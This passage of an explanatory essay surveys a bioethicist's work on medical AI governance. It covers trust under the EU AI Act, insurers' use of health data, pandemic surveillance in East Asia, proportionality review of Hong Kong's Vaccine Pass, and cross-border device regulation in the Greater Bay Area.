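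Validation is still needed. *The evolving field of nephrology*, a report from the European Renal Association's scientific advisory board, finds that most kidney AI remains at the proof-of-concept stage, often trained on past records from a single centre. It also lists liability for a wrong diagnosis among the unresolved concerns. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, the American Society of Nephrology agrees with Ho and Caals that the specialty should help guide the ethics of these tools.

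### Whose knowledge counts

Ho's view of bias broadened when generative AI reached medicine. In *Generative AI and the Foregrounding of Epistemic Injustice in Bioethics*, Ho (2023) argued that many of generative AI's "new-ish" problems draw attention to an older one, epistemic injustice. The term, associated with the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means wronging people as knowers, for instance by giving their word less credit because of who they are.

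Ho accepted that systems such as ChatGPT could help professionals interpret data from many sources with one simple query. But their performance depends on their training data, which may lack diversity of gender, ethnicity, race, social background or religion. The first of his three reasons for taking this seriously is that his own discipline, bioethics, doesn't adequately account for how power and systemic bias affect the way knowledge is made and spread. Marginalised people still lack the capability to participate.

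This goes further than the 2019 duty to find and remove bias. If doctors at a clinic tended to write "anxious" in the notes of migrant women who complained of chest pain, a model trained on those notes would learn the doctors' opinion of the women and very little of what the women said. Collecting records from more migrant women would make the dataset more diverse without correcting the fault. To correct it, someone would have to ask the patients and treat their answers as evidence.

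### Trust under the EU AI Act

Ho returns to the subject of trust in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024). He and Caals argue that the European Union's AI Act, a general law that sorts AI systems by risk, tries to create conditions in which people can reasonably rely on AI without examining every system themselves.

They take the term "proxies of trustworthiness" from Kate Harvey and Graeme Laurie's work on health research. It means the practical tools people use to show that they deserve trust. In research, these include consent and anonymisation. For a high-risk AI system under the Act, they include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to EU rules. The mark lets a hospital rely on checks that others have made.

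Ho and Caals are more relaxed about unexplained outputs here than in the 2019 paper. They concede that, in principle, a fully adaptive system will always lack trustworthiness because people cannot understand how it works, but argue that explainability is only one condition of trustworthiness and that others might justify giving such a system a specific task. This is a sensible change, since doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understood. But it gives limited comfort to the radiologist in the missed-cancer case. A CE mark would show that her software had met the legal requirements, but not that a competent colleague would have relied on it to assess that shadow.

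Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Ho and Caals reply that the Act uses acceptable risk to align AI and regulation, and that it tries to create an environment for trust without engineering trust itself.

Their own hospital example strengthens the criticism. A hospital may have complete, up-to-date procedures and still not earn a patient's trust if the patient suspects that the staff don't care or won't follow them. A certificate can fail to earn trust for the same reason. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and Trust* reports similar criticism from a healthcare perspective, where trust also depends on personal interactions.

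Ho and Caals think the standard proxies will be inadequate in two settings, regulatory sandboxes and tests under real-world conditions. There they expect "participatory trust", in which the parties negotiate the terms and revise them as they learn. In a sandbox, the company and the regulator agree on a written plan. In a real-world test outside a sandbox, participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason, and the company must report serious incidents. Ho's earlier proposal for regulatory networks lacked protections of this kind for individuals. However, Ho and Caals's healthcare examples of such tests are systems that assess eligibility for services or set insurance prices, so the same rules may not cover a diagnostic tool.

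A company that follows its sandbox plan in good faith escapes administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. Whether a doctor who relied on the system must share the cost of compensating an injured patient would still depend on the ordinary law of negligence.

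## Health data, pandemic surveillance and cross-border rules in Asia

Medical AI depends on patient records, which health insurers can also use to predict how much a customer will cost. Ho, Ali and Caals (2020) asked what insurers and regulators would have to do before people could reasonably trust this practice. Their article, *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics*, appeared in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*.

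### What insurers may know

An insurance risk score predicts whether a customer's claims will be high or low relative to their premiums. Most insurers combine the score with other information, such as past claims, before they set a price. Ho and his co-authors thought better prediction might even be necessary for sharing risks fairly, because a scheme that can't forecast its costs may run out of money.

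Detailed scoring also divides customers into smaller groups, and people with expensive illnesses may end up in a pool with few healthy members to share the cost. In 2020 the authors knew of no evidence that this had led insurers to exclude high-risk people. They had evidence of bias in a widely used American algorithm. At any given score, Black patients were much sicker than white patients, because the algorithm treated past spending as a measure of illness and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. But hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care, so it is weaker evidence about how insurers set premiums.

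The article recommends a legal framework for data, clear rules about which information insurers may consider, a role for the people whose data insurers use, and closer cooperation between insurers and regulators.

Ho and colleagues start their account of the legal framework with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Under it, a company may leave a decision with serious effects entirely to software only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The company must also check the system regularly, tell people about it and give them a simple way to challenge the result. Ho and colleagues conclude that an insurer could not reject a claim solely because an algorithm flagged it as fraudulent. But the exceptions they list seem to allow this in some cases, because an insurer might ask for consent when it sells the policy, and someone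 who needs cover would find it hard to refuse.

Their example of a clear rule is from the US Affordable Care Act, which lets insurers consider only five factors when they set premiums: age, location, tobacco use, whether the plan covers a family, and how the insurer and the customer divide the costs. A short list is easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair. Premiums can still vary with race, however, because in a segregated city a person's address is a good indicator of their race. The authors recognise that predictors of cost can correlate with race. Where insurance is compulsory, they want regulators to monitor whether cover is available and affordable, as well as people's health outcomes.

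The third measure would let people help decide how insurers may combine and use their data. The authors connect it to value-based insurance, in which patients pay less for treatments that do the most good. For example, patients would pay little for blood pressure medicine but more for a head scan for an ordinary headache. This is a sensible way to design insurance, but an insurer could do it using only evidence from clinical trials, without giving customers any say over their data.

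Ho and his co-authors want a platform where insurers and regulators work together to make predictions as accurate and transparent as possible. They note that faulty data can cause unfair discrimination, since customers then pay prices that don't match their expected costs. Cases where the prediction is right are harder. Suppose an insurer correctly forecasts the costs of a woman with kidney disease and quadruples her premium. The price matches her expected costs, but she can no longer afford cover. More accurate data won't help her; she needs a rule that forbids the insurer to use the information, or a public scheme that spreads her costs across everyone.

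The authors accept that market forces alone cannot protect the public interest, and note that American law may forbid a public insurer to discriminate by race even when the statistics would justify it. But they also count premiums that better reflect a person's current health as a possible benefit of AI. They do not say how far such pricing should go before it defeats the purpose of insurance.

### Consent and the sharing of benefits

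An insurer that uses hospital records to set prices is making secondary use of them, meaning use for a purpose other than the care they were created for. Asking every patient to consent to each new use would give patients the most control, but it is slow, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which can bias software built from the data. The participatory arrangements in the insurance article are a compromise, since members of a scheme could agree on the conditions before anyone requests the data.

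According to Monash University, Ho has belonged to a regulatory and ethics group of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health since 2016 and to the ethics advisory committee of the Hong Kong Genome Institute since 2021. He also contributed a chapter on biomedical research with big data and AI to *The Future of Bioethics in Singapore* (2021).

Consent allows data to be used but leaves open who benefits from it. In a 2022 paper in *Frontiers in Public Health*, Ho called for a global framework that emphasises fair and equitable sharing of the benefits of AI. The paper concerns "One Digital Health", the use of digital technology in One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. For example, drug-resistant bacteria move between farms, rivers and hospitals, so a program that predicts where resistance will spread would need data from all three,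 probably from several countries.

A dispute over influenza shows why a poorer country might hesitate to contribute. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus from WHO's laboratory network, arguing that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's member states responded in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers that receive samples commit to providing something in return, such as a share of their vaccines.

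Such a bargain is harder to write for AI. A virus sample may lead to an identifiable vaccine, whereas one hospital's data makes a small and almost untraceable contribution to a model trained on millions of records. A country could instead ask for free use of the software, but that would do little for clinics without the equipment to run it.

### From infection control to everyday care

The COVID-19 pandemic gave governments an urgent reason to collect health data without settling these questions first. Ho, Caals and Haihong Zhang wrote about East Asia's response in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*. Governments in the region introduced social distancing quickly, drawing on their experience with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) almost two decades earlier. They also used "smart city" technology, including thermal cameras and digital tracing of people at risk of infection,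 and health services used chatbots.

These tools differ in how much personal data they require. A thermal camera at an office entrance can detect a visitor's fever without identifying anyone or storing the image. Digital tracing has to record where people went or whom they met, because its purpose is to find them later. A chatbot may collect details about symptoms, medicines and worries that a patient would otherwise share only with a nurse.

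Ho, Caals and Zhang were particularly interested in how this technology spread beyond infection control. With schools closed and adults working from home, people relied on digital services for much of their work and social life, on a scale that few had thought practical. In healthcare, chatbots took over some work from hospitals and helped people manage chronic diseases at home. This last change is probably the hardest to reverse, because a clinic that has moved its routine diabetes advice to a chatbot may no longer have the nurses who used to give it, whereas a building manager can switch off a thermal camera when an epidemic ends.

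Governments also later found new uses for data they already held. Singapore's government had told the public that it would use data from TraceTogether, its contact-tracing system, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then passed a law limiting this access to serious offences. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of bank customers red, which stopped many of them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The two cases are very different, because Singapore's police had a general legal power to demand evidence, while the authorities in Zhengzhou punished the officials responsible. But in both cases, the people who had supplied the data had no say in its new use.

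### Testing a measure for proportionality

Proportionality, the principle that a government may restrict a right only as far as its purpose justifies, is one legal answer to such problems. Ho applies it to digital epidemic measures in Hong Kong in a chapter of *Proportionality* (Oxford University Press, 2026), edited by Biller-Andorno, März and colleagues.

Hong Kong's government made its pandemic rules under a public health ordinance that gave it extensive powers. Li and Wan (2021) explain in *COVID-19 control and preventive measures* that courts can review such measures in four stages. A court decides whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it is rationally connected to that aim, and whether it goes further than necessary. The court then weighs the benefit to society against the burden on the individual.

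In February 2022, Hong Kong introduced the Vaccine Pass, which required people to show proof of vaccination before entering restaurants, shopping centres and certain other premises. One woman challenged it in court, arguing, among other things, that it threatened her access to food. According to a summary by the Hong Kong Department of Justice, the court rejected her arguments and held that the pass satisfied the proportionality test.

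The first stage is easy to satisfy because protecting life and keeping hospitals running are legitimate aims. The second depends on which aim the government relies on. By early 2022 the vaccines were much better at preventing severe illness than at preventing infection, so the pass had a stronger connection to raising vaccination rates, which were low among older residents, than to keeping the virus out of restaurants. At the third stage, a challenger might propose a recent negative test as an alternative. The government could reply that a test would not protect that person from severe illness the following week. The fourth stage would be harder for the government if someone could not safely have the vaccine and had no exemption, or could not buy groceries without the pass.

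Digital records of people's movements need a separate justification. A paper certificate can prove vaccination, so the need for proof does not by itself justify keeping an electronic record of every café a person enters. The government would have to justify that record by the needs of contact tracing, and the justification would expire once tracing stopped. A court hearing a challenge to a single rule is not well placed to notice this, because it usually looks at the measure as it stood at one time. In Singapore, the problem arose when the authorities put existing data to a second use.

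The judgment also bears on Ho's argument from human rights. The applicant relied on the right to food in Article 11 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, but the court held that this article had no force of law in Hong Kong because local legislation had not incorporated it. Ho bases his case for public participation on the human right to science, which comes from the same treaty. A Hong Kong patient who invoked that right would probably meet the same objection unless she could point to a local law that gave it effect. The right can still guide legislators, but proportionality is much more useful to someone who wants to challenge a measure in court.

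### Three legal systems in one region

The Greater Bay Area consists of Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in the mainland province of Guangdong. Many patients cross its internal borders for treatment, but each of the three jurisdictions has its own legal system. According to the University of Hong Kong, Ho was a co-investigator on Gilberto Leung's 2022 project, *Regulatory Governance of AI in Medicine in the Greater Bay Area*. Ho then published a chapter in 2024 on the convergence of the region's rules for AI software as a medical device. Ho's article "Governance of medical AI in the greater Bay Area in Southern China" appeared in *Policy Studies* online in 2025 and in print in 2026.

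The rules in mainland China and Hong Kong have not yet converged. On the mainland, a medical device, including AI software, normally needs registration with the National Medical Products Administration. Hong Kong has no equivalent legal requirement. It relies on a voluntary list maintained by the Department of Health, as Chan, Yip and Chiu (2026) describe in *A collaborative academic vision for Hong Kong's medical device regulatory transformation*. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices (AI-MD)* (2024) is a technical reference for makers of AI products within that system. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Hong Kong also has no law specifically about AI, so general laws on matters such as data protection and discrimination apply.

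To change this, the Hong Kong government planned in February 2026 to introduce a statutory framework for devices and to open a Hong Kong Centre for Medical Products Regulation by the end of the year. Chan and colleagues expect stronger checks before sale and better surveillance afterwards. Two of the three have interests in surgical robotics companies, and the group welcomes the reform partly because a respected regulator would make local products more credible.

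Companies have a practical reason to want a local body that validates new devices. In *Miracles in operation* (Li, 2025), Benny Lo Ping-lai of the Hong Kong MedTech Association complains that without one, companies must win approval from an outside authority, such as the FDA or the mainland regulator, before they can register in Hong Kong. This can mean running trials abroad, a heavy burden for a start-up.

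Macao also has its own regulatory framework, but under a scheme that began in 2020, a hospital in Guangdong can use an approval from Macao in the same way as one from Hong Kong.

### A device crosses the border

The Hong Kong and Macao Medicine and Equipment Connect lets designated hospitals in nine Guangdong cities use products from Hong Kong or Macao that the mainland regulator has not registered. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trace the scheme's first five years in *Cross-jurisdictional access to innovative drugs and devices*.

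The first device to cross the border was a magnetic rod for children with a curved spine. A surgeon attaches the rod to the spine, and doctors lengthen it with a remote control outside the body as the child grows. Lengthening a conventional rod requires repeated surgery, so the magnetic version saves a child about ten operations.

In January 2021 the authorities chose the University of Hong Kong–Shenzhen Hospital as the scheme's only pilot site. That May its surgeons implanted the rod in a nine-year-old. The national regulator did not repeat the scientific assessment. China's State Council had authorised the Guangdong government to approve urgently needed products itself, and the province's role was administrative. According to Peng and colleagues, the province relies on the decision in Hong Kong or Macao as its evidence.

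That arrangement relies heavily on Hong Kong's voluntary list. If Lo is right that listing depends on approval elsewhere, the only full scientific review of a product used in a Shenzhen operating theatre may have taken place in the United States. Relying on an earlier review is reasonable when the first regulator did its work well and the patients are similar, but a mistake can then pass through two more authorities without anyone rechecking the original data.

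The rules make the hospital fully responsible for the safety risks of imported products and require it to store them separately, restrict who may prescribe them and report harm. The Shenzhen hospital also uses an ethics committee and consent forms in two languages. By the end of 2025, the scheme had grown to 71 hospitals and more than 17,000 recorded patient encounters, and a catalogue published in February 2026 contained 70 devices and 45 drugs. The Shenzhen hospital had been the first to introduce 27 products, but several hospitals in the second group had introduced none by late 2024. Many patients have to pay for the products themselves.

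Under the scheme, one authority accepts another's decision, so the three jurisdictions did not have to adopt the same device law. This approach is quicker than aligning their laws, and it suits a metal rod because the rod does not change when it crosses a border.

Software would be more difficult. Suppose a hospital in Foshan, one of the nine cities, wants to import an eye-screening program from Hong Kong. Six months after Hong Kong lists the program, the maker releases an update there. The hospital must find out whether its approval covers the update, and if it keeps the old version, doctors in the two cities may get different results from the same photograph. The program may also send each photograph to a server in Hong Kong for analysis, which would move the patient's health data across a legal border even though she stays in Foshan.

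Regulators could deal with the updates by agreeing on a change plan in advance and accepting each other's tests. A December 2024 regulation in Guangdong also helps by letting evidence from patients treated under the scheme support an application for national registration. For software, such evidence could show whether a program developed elsewhere works on local patients. But Peng and colleagues find that the systems for collecting this evidence remain fragmented, and they want closer collaboration with Hong Kong and Macao.

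Data flow may be the larger obstacle. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), China's AI ambitions push it to combine domestic health data while it tightens restrictions on foreign access. International clinical trials go ahead, but they typically depend on strong Chinese partners, and the authorities manage access case by case. Even the rules on health information within the mainland are fragmented and poorly targeted at medical AI, according to Tian and Ning (2026) in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China*.

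Hong Kong's government has faced a similar problem outside medicine. In May 2026, its deputy justice secretary, Cheung Kwok-kwan, told legislators that differing data rules in Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao were a major obstacle to building a shared AI model for legal services, according to MLex's *Hong Kong flags cross-border data hurdles* (2026). A shared medical model would face the same differences in data rules and would also need patient records.
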